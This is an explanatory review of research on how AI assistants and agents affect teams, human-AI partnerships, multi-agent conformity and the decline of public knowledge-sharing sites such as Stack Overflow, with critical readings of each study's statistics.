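The second experiment added an assistant to each team. Twenty teams of three or four (69 people) had 40 minutes on a video call to work out which rules made treasure chests "cursed". For example, one curse applied only if the gems on a chest were apart. Every five to seven minutes, an "AI Puzzle Master" played a recorded clue, but it couldn't hear or answer anyone. The clues were either helpful or unhelpful, and the voice was either human or robotic, with five teams for each combination.

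The researchers tracked which names teams used for the things in the puzzle. One team called the gems "diamonds" all seven times it mentioned them in the first 15 minutes. Then the assistant said "gems", and the team used that word for its next eight mentions. Another team kept saying "heart" after the assistant said "quadruple bypass", even though the team trusted the assistant.

Across all teams, the share of mentions that used the assistant's name for a curse rose by 6 percentage points after the assistant had used it. This estimate allows for changes over the same period in names that the assistant hadn't just used. It differed between the four versions:

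| Assistant | Change in use of its names for the curses |
| --- | --- |
| Helpful, human voice | +15 points |
| Unhelpful, human voice | +11 points |
| Helpful, robotic voice | +6 points |
| Unhelpful, robotic voice | −1 point |

Riedl and colleagues conclude that teams resisted an unhelpful assistant's words for the central parts of the task but not for side matters such as the gems. The table supports the conclusion about the central parts only for the robotic voice, because the unhelpful human voice had nearly as large an effect as the helpful one.

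The effect on attention was clearer. Teams talked more about whatever the assistant had just mentioned (regression coefficient 0.35, p < .001), even when they distrusted it and its clue was misleading. An assistant that raises the wrong issue in a meeting can therefore use up the group's time even if nobody believes it.

The results for shared mental models are much weaker. Members rated statements such as "my team knows specific strategies for completing various tasks", and the researchers measured how closely ratings within a team agreed. Three people who all strongly agree would count as perfectly aligned even if each had a different strategy in mind. Agreement differed between the four versions, but the reported test result (F = 5.5) would normally give a p-value of about .002, not the reported .041. The test also treated 69 people as separate cases, although agreement is a property of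 a team and there were only 20 teams.

The researchers measured cohesion by counting pronouns. Teams with the helpful human voice said "we" more than any other pronoun, while those with the unhelpful human voice rarely said it. Teams with the unhelpful robotic voice seemed the most cohesive, perhaps because they could unite against an obvious outsider. But the counts are totals across five teams per version, so one talkative team could account for much of the pattern.

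Neither experiment shows whether performance changed, because Riedl and colleagues did not compare the quality of the replies to customers or how much of the puzzle each team solved. Every team also had an assistant, so the results can show that one version led to more cohesion than another, but not whether any version was better or worse than none. The effect is also not specific to AI. The researchers expect a printed instruction sheet to have a similar influence, but they point out that a manager can check a sheet before handing it out.

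### Planning and monitoring with an AI in the chat

Teams also have to manage their own work by setting goals, watching the time and changing course when something fails. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration Reconfigures Group Regulation from Socially Shared to Hybrid Co-Regulation*, studied how an AI affects this. They randomly assigned 71 university students to work with or without an AI. There were 24 groups, nearly all of three people. Each group used text chat to discuss a case of academic misconduct and to plan a shopping trip. The AI, OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini, acted as a facilitator that asked for reasons and examples, invited others to speak and summarised, but did not supply answers.

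The researchers divided each conversation into episodes, each about one issue in how the group was working, and ignored the AI's own messages. They then noted whether members handled the issue jointly ("Let's change our method." "Okay, let's do that."), whether one member guided another ("You seem stuck on this step"), or both:

| How members handled an issue | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
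| Jointly only | 94% | 8% |
| One member guiding another only | 0% | 7% |
| Both in the same episode | 6% | 85% |

Members managed their work together almost as often with AI (about 93% of episodes) as without it (100%). These totals include the episodes in the table's bottom row, which also involved joint planning. Without those episodes, the figure for shared planning falls from 94% without AI to 8% with it. Joint discussion of strategy hardly changed (82% of episodes without AI and 83% with it).

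Members also directed and encouraged each other more often with the AI. One member told another what to do in 81% of episodes with the AI, compared with 6% without it, and offered emotional support in 84%, compared with none. The AI thanked people by name and asked them to explain themselves, so members may have copied its manner, much as people in the customer service experiment picked up an assistant's words.

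The study did not report whether the groups with AI solved the tasks better. More guidance could help a student who is stuck or waste the time of one who isn't. The AI was also designed to act as a facilitator, so the result may not apply to a group that just asks a chatbot for answers.

### Asking the AI before a colleague

People often learn what their colleagues know by asking them questions. Suppose each question Ben asks around the office has a 10% chance of revealing that someone in accounts used to negotiate leases. After 20 questions, he has an 88% chance of having found out. If he takes 15 of those questions to an AI instead, his chance falls to 41%. Because Ben still gets all his answers, nobody may notice this loss until a problem comes up that the AI can't solve and he doesn't know whom to call.

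The loss would be smaller if the AI answered only routine questions, which reveal little about anyone's expertise. Colleagues who are interrupted less might also have more time for difficult questions.

*Workers Better — And Organizations Worse*, from the McCombs business school at the University of Texas, warns that teams may forget how to work together without realising it. In *Being Smart About Smart Tech*, from the same school, Sirkka Jarvenpaa raises a similar concern about working knowledge that staff pass on by word of mouth. These are arguments, and there is less evidence from workplaces.

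Meske and colleagues interviewed 14 people who regularly used generative AI at work, 11 of them daily or almost daily, and found that they often asked the AI before asking a person. Although they had learned what the AI was good at, it kept no lasting record of their own strengths. A colleague who can't answer a question may suggest someone who can, but a chatbot can't do this unless someone has told it what that person knows. The interviewees still trusted people more, especially senior ones, and often checked what the AI told them. Since all 14 were chosen because they used AI regularly, the study can't show how common it is to ask AI first.

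Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, tested the effect of AI use on asking for help with an experiment. They asked 248 US office workers to imagine doing various tasks, with or without an AI, for a presentation due that day. After each scenario, participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they would value, seek and use a named colleague's feedback. The ratings were 0.24 points lower on average when they had used AI:

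| Task | Drop in willingness to involve a colleague after using AI |
| --- | --- |
| Brainstorming | 0.41 |
| Checking a piece of work | 0.26 |
| Seeking reassurance | 0.17 (could be due to chance) |
| Looking up information | 0.12 (could be due to chance) |

The drop was smallest for looking things up, where people were already least inclined to ask anyone. The larger drop for brainstorming may matter more, because talking through ideas can reveal things a colleague knows that nobody thought to ask about. Whether the AI assisted or did the whole task made no clear difference, and neither did its access to company documents.

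These are intentions in imagined situations, reported by people who already used AI at work and didn't distrust it. Chow and colleagues cite a survey of service employees in China with a similar result, in which those who worked more with AI sought less help. But they also cite research in which frequent AI users felt lonelier and more in need of company, and helped their colleagues more, which is another way to find out what colleagues do and don't know.

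There is fairly good evidence that people expect to ask colleagues somewhat less after using AI, but so far no direct evidence that they know less about their colleagues' expertise. None of these studies asked people to name who in their organisation knows what and then checked the answers.

There is better evidence of a related loss, that of knowledge that one person has and others lack. Meske and colleagues cite research by Andreas Fügener and others in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but left them with less of this knowledge. Small groups gained from the advice, but larger ones could do worse, as in the earlier example of 25 people with one adviser. If everyone relies on the same source, people have less reason to remember who knows what, because fewer of them know anything different.

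AI might also repair some of the damage. Companies have long tried to keep directories of their employees' expertise, but the entries go out of date and people stop using them. *Hivemind* (2026) proposes that each employee's AI agent record decisions and past failures as they come up in daily work, so that colleagues' agents can search them. The records would include only what people happen to mention to the AI. There could also be more of them than anyone keeps in order, a risk that *Generative AI and Organisational Collective Intelligence* raises about AI-written documents in general.

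A simpler remedy is to let colleagues see each other's conversations with the AI. In the experiment by Chow and colleagues, willingness to involve a colleague was 0.31 points higher when people used the AI in a shared workspace than when they used it privately. About half of the AI scenarios involved private use and half shared use, so the overall drop of 0.24 implies a drop of roughly 0.4 for private use and less than 0.1 for shared use. Participants said they wouldn't have to explain the problem from scratch and that others could see they had already tried. Some people might ask the AI fewer questions if their colleagues were watching, but colleagues could see what those who did ask were working on, and someone who knew the answer could step in.

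## AI systems as members of the group

The assistants discussed so far mostly answered members' questions or prompted them to speak. An AI agent can also do a share of the work, and the group's manager will then want to know whether the group does better with it.

### Beating the person and beating the AI

People can improve with an AI's help and still do worse than the AI alone, as in the quiz that an LLM joined. The harder test is whether people and AI together do better than either does alone.

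*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Combinations tended to do worse than the better partner at making decisions, and did comparatively better at creating content. They tended to outperform the better partner when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI.

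Simple arithmetic helps explain that last pattern. Suppose Ana is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. She has to choose between their answers only when they disagree, and in those cases exactly one of them is right.

| AI's accuracy alone | Questions on which they disagree | Disagreements Ana must settle correctly to beat the better of the two |
| --- | --- | --- |
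| 70% | 42% | More than 50% |
| 90% | 34% | More than 79% |
| 97% | 31% | More than 93% |

With an equally good partner, Ana only has to choose slightly better than chance. With an AI that is right 97% of the time, she would usually do better to accept all its answers.

More accurate models therefore make it easier for a person and an AI together to outperform the person alone, but harder for them to outperform the AI alone. Models have improved a lot since the experiments in the 2024 analysis. Researchers have also begun to test AI in teams of several people and as a partner that acts without waiting for instructions. But the two largest experiments below didn't test the AI alone, so they can't show whether people added anything to what it would have done.

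### One person with AI or two people without it

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with AI at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In 2024, 791 employees spent a day on real problems from their own business units, such as developing a new product or packaging. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts rated the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing how each had been produced.

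| Who worked on the problem | Average quality, in standard deviations above one person without AI | Proposals rated in the top 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Adding a colleague to someone who already had AI barely changed average quality. Pairs with AI scored 0.15 higher than pairs without it, but that difference could be due to chance.

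In the last column, pairs with AI produced a top proposal 15.0% of the time, against 7.7% for individuals with AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that AI and teamwork may be especially powerful together for producing exceptional ideas. But a pair uses twice as much labour as one person, so a fairer comparison is with two people who work separately and submit two proposals. If each has AI and an independent 7.7% chance of a top proposal, the chance that at least one succeeds is 14.8% (1 − 0.923²), almost the same as for a pair. Without AI, the same calculation gives two separate workers an 11.3% chance, against 9.5% for a pair.

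This comparison assumes that the company can recognise the better proposal and that two people using the same AI don't produce nearly the same proposal. Even so, the figures give little reason to think that pairs with AI produced more top ideas than the same people would have separately.

#### Choosing between ideas

Participants first listed five ideas and then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI, whether alone or in pairs. Choosing at random would give 20%. AI had improved all five ideas enough that the ones people chose with AI were still better on average.

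Dell'Acqua and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the poorer choices. AI responses tend to support what people suggest, whereas a colleague may object, and people may understand an idea less well if AI helped to write it. The hospital committee from the first section already has its candidate sites and only needs to choose, so it might benefit less from this kind of AI than a team that needs new ideas.

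#### Losing the specialist's point of view

When working alone without AI, R&D staff tended to propose technical solutions, while commercial staff tended to propose market-focused ones. With AI, this difference disappeared. Someone working alone probably benefits from considering both the technical and the market side. But a committee that includes an engineer and a marketer to hear two views may hear only one if both have consulted the same AI.

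The gap in quality between each participant's best and worst ideas was about the same with and without AI. This is consistent with the earlier evidence of homogenisation, because ideas on the same subject can still differ in quality.

It is also unclear how much the employees contributed. In many proposals, more than three quarters of the sentences came from the AI, and the experiment didn't test GPT-4 working alone. Proposals written with AI averaged nearly 900 words, compared with about 380 for those written without it. Length alone probably didn't raise the ratings, since longer proposals written without AI were rated no higher than shorter ones.

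### An AI partner that acts on its own

The Procter & Gamble employees had to ask their AI for help. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) tested an AI partner that could act without being asked. They randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, without telling them which. Each pair had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report.

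Every ten seconds, the software prompted the model to decide whether to act. The model could send a message, edit the text, or choose or generate a picture. It could do everything a human partner could except submit the finished ad. Another 1,168 people then rated the resulting 11,024 ads.

#### Results of random assignment

| Outcome | With an AI partner, compared with a human partner |
| --- | --- |
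| Ads per person | 50% more |
| Quality of the text (1 to 7) | 0.32 points higher |
| Quality of the image (1 to 7) | 0.14 points lower |
| Variety of the text | Lower |
| Messages each person sent | 56% more |
| Direct edits each person made to the text | 73% fewer |
| Share of the text work left to the partner | 58%, compared with 50% |

The first row shows output per human worker, so it divides a human pair's ads by two but a human–AI pair's by one. The totals imply that human pairs made about 7.7 ads per pair and human–AI pairs about 5.8. The AI therefore added less output than a second person would have, though an employer would have only one person to pay. No one in the experiment worked alone, so it can't show whether people made more ads with the AI than they would have without a partner.

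The share of messages about the task was 24% higher with an AI partner than with a human one, and the share that was social or emotional was 19% lower, based on a language model's sorting of the messages. But people with an AI partner sent 56% more messages overall, so they probably sent more social or emotional messages than people with a human partner did (0.81 × 1.56 ≈ 1.26, or about 26% more).

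Ju and Aral also ran 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they appeared about 4.9 million times. They found no significant difference between the two kinds of pair in clicks, cost per click or how long people spent reading the report. Ads with better text got slightly more clicks, and Ju and Aral estimate that AI partners' improvements to the text raised the click rate by about 1%. This estimate is less certain than the overall result because they did not randomly assign text quality, so ads with better text may have differed in other ways too.

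#### Which pairs did best

Evidence on how to work with an AI partner is weaker, because people chose their own way of working. Ads were rated higher when people wrote to the AI mainly about the task and lower when they chatted more. People who left more of the writing to the AI produced better text, but it was more like everyone else's, and they submitted fewer ads.

The paper's abstract presents some of these links as effects, but its limitations section describes them as correlational. People with more AI experience may give clearer instructions and also make better ads for other reasons. The link between task-focused messages and output was also tiny. The coefficients imply that someone who wrote only about the task would submit about half an ad more than someone who never mentioned it. Among human pairs, the relationship was much stronger and in the opposite direction, so people who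 sent a larger share of social messages submitted more ads.

#### Knowing that a partner is an AI

Ju and Aral report that 94.5% of people with an AI partner recognised that it was an AI. In the three-person chats that Yan and colleagues studied, people could barely tell AI from human teammates. Part of the difference comes from the scoring. Ju and Aral asked people to rate on a seven-point scale whether their partner had been an AI, and counted the neutral midpoint as a yes. This rule also counted 43% of people with a human partner as thinking their partner was an AI.

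People can behave differently when they know that a group member is an AI. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by exploiting a partner who cooperates. Bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when the partners learned they were playing with bots. An employer that is open about which group members are AI may therefore see smaller benefits than those found in experiments that conceal this.

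### The person's own ideas

The joint score of a person and an AI doesn't show what happens to the person's own contribution. *Creative or Uncreative Partner* compared 68 human pairs with 72 human-GPT-4o pairs. The partners listed unusual uses for objects and wrote short stories, taking turns going first.

Human-AI pairs seemed more creative than human pairs, mainly because GPT-4o wrote more. Their ideas were no more original or varied, and people's own ideas were less creative when their partner was an AI. Human pairs also worked together more effectively as the session went on. An employer who looked only at the joint output could therefore miss a decline in the person's contribution.

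### A search in which people and AI helped each other

*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of people, groups of AI agents and groups of both, a comparison that the larger experiments lack. Players tried to find a hidden word, such as "compass". After each guess, the player received a score, up to about 202, for how close the guess was in meaning to the hidden word.

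Each game had ten rounds. In each round, one player made ten guesses and passed the best one to the next player as a hint. In the hybrid games, the researchers randomly assigned each round to a person or to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They did not tell people that some hints might come from an AI.

| Group | Average of the best scores reached by each round |
| --- | --- |
| People and Gemini | 87.8 |
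| Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 | 72.8 |
| Gemini only | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.1 only | 64.1 |

Hybrid groups of people and AI scored highest, followed by human groups and then Gemini-only groups. The score averages all ten rounds, so groups that improve early score higher. Human groups caught up with the hybrid groups by the last two rounds, so the main benefit of adding AI over the full game was faster improvement.

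Gemini-only groups stayed close to the hint in 99% of rounds, even when the hint was poor. While searching for "compass", they clustered around words such as the names of musical instruments. People were more willing to abandon a poor hint and try something unrelated. In a hybrid group, a person could move the search to a better area, and Gemini could then explore it quickly.

Li and colleagues describe people and AI as adapting to each other. The evidence is clearer for the AI, which scored much higher in hybrid groups than in Gemini-only ones. People in hybrid groups guessed a greater variety of words but individually scored no higher than people in human-only groups. The AI's improvement also doesn't show that it changed its strategy in response to people, since a player that always stays close to the hint will do better with better hints.

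#### Mixing two models

Mixing Gemini with GPT-5.1 improved on Gemini alone by 7.6 points, about a third of the 22.5-point gain from mixing Gemini with people. The mixed-model groups tried no greater variety of words than Gemini did alone, which fits the earlier finding that models from different companies produce similar ideas. The gain probably came from something else, perhaps from each model guessing some words that the other would not.

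The researchers also tried making the AI's answers more random, showing it the full history of guesses, and letting agents pass on longer advice, but none of this helped. They don't report telling the AI to guess far from a poor hint, which would be the obvious way to make it search more like a person. Guessing single words is also a narrow test of creativity, and newer models may search differently.

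### Whether AI agents make good groups

Once a company has set up one AI agent, it can easily run fifty. By Condorcet's reasoning, a group of fifty should do very well if its members are usually right and err independently. But copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes because they have the same training, and several studies have found that agents also influence each other strongly.

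#### Following the majority

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as support for renewable energy or for fossil fuels. In a typical run, 50 agents based on the same model each held one of the two opinions. The researchers repeatedly picked an agent at random, told it every other agent's current opinion and asked which opinion it supported. The agents exchanged no arguments and had no memory of earlier rounds.

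One formula fitted the behaviour of nearly all the models:

chance of choosing A = ½ [1 + tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*))]

Here *m* runs from −1, when every agent supports B, to 1, when every agent supports A. The parameter *β* measures how strongly agents tend to follow the majority, and *h* measures the model's own bias towards A. The function tanh rises in an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1.

Suppose *β* is 2 and only five of the 50 agents support A, so *m* is −0.8:

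| Model's own leaning towards A | Chance of choosing A in an evenly split group | Chance of choosing A when 10% support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak (*h* = 0.1) | 60% | 6% |
| Strong (*h* = 0.4) | 83% | 17% |

With the weak leaning, 10% of agents support A but only 6% of those asked choose it, so its support shrinks. The group stays with B, although it would have moved towards A from an even split. With the strong leaning, support for A grows from 10% towards 17%, which makes the next agents more likely to choose it, and B eventually loses its majority. For this value of *β*, the leaning must exceed about 0.27 to overturn the majority for B.

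De Marzo and colleagues checked this prediction by starting groups with 95% of agents on the side that the model did not favour. The formula correctly predicted which groups stayed on that side and which switched to the favoured one. Gemini groups could get stuck on about 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with 30% for ChatGPT. Groups of agents running Gemma, Google's open model, always went back to favouring renewable energy, however large the initial majority for fossil fuels.

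These questions were mostly matters of opinion, so an agent that followed the majority was not making a factual mistake. But *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports follow-up research suggesting that models also adopt wrong answers in this way. If they do, fifty agents that see each other's answers may together have little more information than the first few that replied.

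Letting agents argue doesn't reliably solve the problem. Bertalanič and Fortuna found in *The Cost of Consensus* that copies of one model debating each other often did worse on hard tests than a single copy working alone, because they gave in to each other and amplified their errors. Other research has found that debate between two agents makes answers more accurate. The result may depend on how hard the questions are, and on whether agents change their answers because of good arguments or just because others disagree.

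#### What happens as the group grows

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) examines how agents settle on a convention when neither option is better. In each round of a game, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. They gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Agents remember only their own recent rounds. According to NERDS (2026), a Danish research group involved in the study, nobody tells the agents that they belong to a larger group.

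Groups nearly always eventually agreed on one word, but not always the one that agents preferred at the start. Playing the game sometimes strengthened an initial preference, sometimes created one where the agents had been neutral, and sometimes reversed one. Agents based on Meta's Llama model initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more came to favour "gay".

A reversal is possible because agents' first choices can favor one word while their later reactions favor another. Suppose most agents start with word A, but after a mismatch they switch from A to B more readily than from B to A. Over many rounds, B can then win despite being less popular at first. Testing an agent once, before it has met any others, would not reveal how it reacts to mismatches.

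In small groups, a few lucky early matches can decide the outcome. In larger groups, luck averages out and the underlying tendency prevails more often. For one pair of words, groups of GPT-4o agents chose the favoured word in 63% of runs at a small group size, rising to 98% and then 100% as the group grew. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Flint and colleagues simulated the larger groups from the models' recorded choices because running thousands of agents directly would have been too expensive.

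These larger groups are more likely to reach the same outcome every time, but unlike larger juries in Condorcet's theorem, they are not more likely to be right, because neither of the words they choose between is correct. The results suggest that a test with a few agents may not predict what thousands will do. The outcome can also change with the model. When choosing between "her" and "his", groups based on two of the models settled on "her" and groups based on the other two settled on "his", although individual agents had nearly identical preferences.

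#### Conversations that don't move on

A group that has to come up with new ideas also needs to avoid repeating the same ones. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let three agents talk for up to 1,000 rounds with no topic or goal. The agents kept using new words, but what they said stayed close in meaning to the start of the conversation. Separate conversations were also similar in content. Discussions among people on Reddit, matched for topic and length, were more varied.

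Kong and colleagues then tried 13 ways of making the conversations more varied. They gave agents different personas, removed their memories, combined models from different companies and changed the number of agents. They also made the models' word choice more random. At the highest setting, one model used about 36 times as many different words as at the lowest, but the meaning of its conversations shifted less.

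No method reliably helped. Training a model to produce varied output made separate conversations less alike, but only because each became a different kind of repetitive nonsense. Most versions were run only three times, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Researchers still disagree about why groups of AI agents lose variety in their ideas. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) attributes this mainly to how the agents are connected, and found that groups with dominant senior members produced less varied ideas than groups of junior ones. But Kong and colleagues saw a similar pattern when one model talked to itself, so influence between agents can't be the only cause. They suspect that a model keeps returning to the same themes because each new sentence builds on the text so far.

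The Reddit conversations also had the advantage that new people could join with something they had just read or seen, while the three agents had only each other's words. Agents that search the web or run experiments also receive new information, so these results apply best to agents that only talk to each other. A company that wants fifty different ideas would probably do better to give its agents different sources and keep them apart at first than to put them all in one conversation.

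### Forecasting bots and professional forecasters

Groups of AI agents can have these weaknesses and still match groups of people. In Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), a team of forecasting bots nearly tied with a team of professional forecasters.

Forecasting avoids some of the problems of the earlier experiments because fresh news keeps arriving and forecasts can eventually be checked against events. A tie between two teams is evidence that the bots are accurate, but it isn't evidence of collective intelligence, because it doesn't show whether the bots did better together than the best of them did alone.

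A tie makes it easier for people and AI together to improve on the better of the two. Suppose the two teams' errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.5. By the earlier formula, the average of their forecasts would have 25% less error variance than either team's forecasts alone. This benefit would shrink if the bots improved while the correlation stayed the same. Once the professionals' typical error was about 30% larger than the bots', a simple average would do worse than the bots alone.

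## Contributing to shared knowledge in large communities

Strangers have already worked out most of what any one person needs to know and written it down in reference works, scientific papers and online forums. A large community benefits from this only while people keep finding things out and making them public. Together they create a knowledge commons, a shared store that anyone can use and add to. Examples include Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions.

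### Why people may share too little

A post that solves a problem is a public good, because reading it doesn't use it up and people who never post can read it too. The writer does the work, but most of the benefit goes to other people.

Suppose 100 clinics use the same booking software and an update breaks it. Ana is the first to notice. She takes two hours to find a fix and 15 minutes to post it on a forum, where each of the other 99 clinics finds it in five minutes. Altogether the clinics spend ten and a half hours on the problem.

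Now suppose a chatbot can guide anyone to the fix in 30 minutes. Ana asks it, saves an hour and three quarters, and posts nothing. The others ask it too, and together the clinics spend 50 hours. Because Ana doesn't post the fix, every other clinic spends an extra 25 minutes, but she loses no time herself.

If the chatbot needed only five minutes per clinic, the clinics would spend about eight hours in total, less than with Ana's post. But chatbots can help with such faults partly because developers trained them on posts like the one Ana didn't write. When the software next fails in a new way, people and future models will have one less record to learn from.

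Ana never had much reason to spend those 15 minutes. But before chatbots, people who were stuck often had to ask in public, and the question and its answers stayed online for others to read. AI removes much of the need to ask in public.

### What researchers expected in 2024

Burton, Lopez-Lopez, Hechtlinger and colleagues (2024), in *How large language models can reshape collective intelligence*, set out the benefits and risks of language models for groups of all sizes. The table follows the summary in the Max Planck Society's *How can we make the best possible use of large language models*:

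| Expected effect | Later evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Translation and writing help let more people take part | Little direct evidence on who contributes |
| AI speeds up ideas and helps people find common ground | Experiments found some gains, such as better-rated stories and the agreement reached with the Habermas Machine |
| People have less motive to add to Wikipedia or Stack Overflow | Several studies found less activity, though they measured behaviour and not motives |
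| Information becomes less open and less varied | Models give less varied information than a web search |
| People wrongly think that most others share a view | Only indirect evidence, from the narrow range of claims that models make |

The last risk arises because models learn from online text, and some minorities write little of it. A user who never sees a minority's view in a chatbot's answers may conclude that hardly anyone holds it. Researchers could test this by asking users what they think other people believe and comparing their answers with what those people actually believe.

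### The decline of Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow received about 60,000 posts a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and about 40,000 six months later. But weekly posts had been falling since 2016, when there were about 110,000, so the drop alone doesn't show that ChatGPT was responsible.

del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, therefore compared it with four similar sites. Two were programming forums for Russia and China, where ChatGPT was officially unavailable. The others were mathematics forums, because early ChatGPT was bad at mathematics. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change on the comparison sites from the change on Stack Overflow, so anything that affects all the sites equally cancels out.

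By this measure, activity on Stack Overflow was 25% lower after six months, and 15% lower on average over the whole period. The researchers consider 25% a minimum, since some users of the comparison sites also had access to ChatGPT.

The method assumes that the sites would have kept moving in parallel without ChatGPT. They had done so during 2022, but a slump that hit only English-speaking programmers that winter would look like an effect of ChatGPT. Two other findings make AI the more likely cause. Posts fell most for widely used programming languages, for which models had the most training text. And *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) found no decline in Reddit's programming communities, so programmers had not just become less active online. A Boston University summary (2025) quotes the researchers' suggestion that social ties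 protect a community. People who come partly for the company have a reason to stay even when a chatbot can answer their questions.

The 25% drop in posts probably means a smaller drop in new knowledge, because even a well-liked post can repeat what an earlier one explained. But ChatGPT wasn't replacing only poor questions, since newcomers and experts cut back on posting by similar amounts and the votes that posts received hardly changed.

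#### Which questions disappeared

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, extended the record to late 2025. They had an AI grade 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total to 7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The code in the questions also became more complex, by a measure that doesn't depend on the AI's grading.

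Han and colleagues conclude that easy knowledge is eroding while complex knowledge persists. Their percentages can't establish that complex knowledge persists, because they are shares of a shrinking total. If the total number of questions fell by more than about 72%, people would be asking fewer advanced questions than before, even with advanced questions at 54% of the total.

They also report that the loss of easy questions was concentrated in subjects with many earlier posts, but the evidence from subject tags is weaker than it sounds. After ChatGPT's release, the weekly trend in the share of basic questions worsened by 0.13 percentage points for common tags and by 0.11 for rare ones. Only the first change is statistically significant, but rare tags make up about 0.2% of all tags that people used, so the estimate for them is imprecise. A comparison of 30 programming languages supports the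 claim better because the mix of questions changed more in the widely used ones.

One rare tag, for questions about building software on OpenAI's models, grew almost nineteenfold, from 0.008% to 0.150% of the total. People may still ask in public about things too new for a model to have learned, which would keep the forum useful, though in a smaller role.

#### Programmers who produce more and discuss less

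*Coding Alone?* (Jiang, 2026) followed about 38,000 freelance programmers from 2019 to 2025 on GitHub, a site where people publish and discuss code. Before mid-2022, when a programmer's output was one standard deviation above their usual level, their public participation, such as reviewing other people's code and commenting on their projects, was about 0.31 higher. After mid-2022, the figure was about 0.18. The link weakened most for exchanges that a chatbot can easily replace, such as troubleshooting. Among 237 programmers who answered a survey, the link weakened around the time each of them started using AI.

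If AI raised people's output while they kept commenting as much as before, the link would weaken without any loss to the commons.

#### Wikipedia

The evidence on Wikipedia is thinner. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, cite a 2025 study by Lyu and others, which found that people read and wrote fewer articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. But people already had less reason to visit Wikipedia before chatbots because, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note, Google displays facts from Wikipedia beside its search results. Search engines may therefore account for some of any long-term decline.

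#### Lost or only hidden

Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that people may be doing the same reasoning in private chats and company wikis. In that case the knowledge still exists, but a stranger with the same problem can't find it. AI companies may learn from their users' conversations, but this helps only the company that owns the conversations.

People may also use the time they save to contribute new knowledge. A programmer who fixes an easy bug in five minutes may spend the afternoon on a hard one and publish the solution. Kallel and El Louadi say that if this were common, it would refute the main argument for a collapse of shared knowledge.

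### A model of knowledge collapse

That argument comes from Acemoglu, an economist and Nobel laureate, and his two co-authors. In their model, knowledge collapse means that a community's general knowledge dwindles to nothing in the long run. It works as follows:

1. A good decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. Specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge.
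2. People who work to understand their own case also add a little to general knowledge. They ignore this benefit when deciding how hard to work, because it goes almost entirely to others.
3. General knowledge goes out of date, for example when new diseases appear.
4. AI gives advice on the specific case. The better the advice, the less people gain from their own effort, so they make less of it.
5. General knowledge shrinks. This makes specific knowledge less useful, so people make even less effort.

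The stock of general knowledge, *X*, is a precision (one divided by the variance of the community's estimate). It changes from one period to the next like this:

1 / *X*next = 1 / (*X* + *A*) + *D*

People's effort adds *A* to the stock of knowledge, *X*, and changes in the world add uncertainty, *D*. The next *X* is 1 / (1/(*X* + *A*) + *D*). If *D* is 0.25 and both *X* and *A* are 2, this is 1 / (1/4 + 0.25), so *X* stays at 2. If AI advice cuts *A* to 1, the stock falls to 1.71. People now gain less from effort, so *A* might fall to 0.7, and the stock then falls to 1.51.

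#### Where the decline stops

Whether the stock of shared knowledge levels off or falls to zero depends on how much people reduce their effort when the reward for it falls, which economists call the elasticity of effort. With an elasticity of 4, a 1% fall in the reward cuts effort by about 4%.

When the stock is already very small, halving it cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, halving the stock only halves people's actual effort, so effort falls more slowly than the need for it and the decline eventually stops. With an elasticity of 6, which is above the dividing line of 4, effort falls to an eighth and the decline continues to zero.

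Above that line, a community that starts with enough knowledge can still keep most of it, provided the AI isn't too accurate. Past a certain accuracy, the community's knowledge always collapses. Below the line, knowledge shrinks but doesn't vanish at any given level of accuracy. Even there, greater AI accuracy first raises people's welfare and then lowers it.

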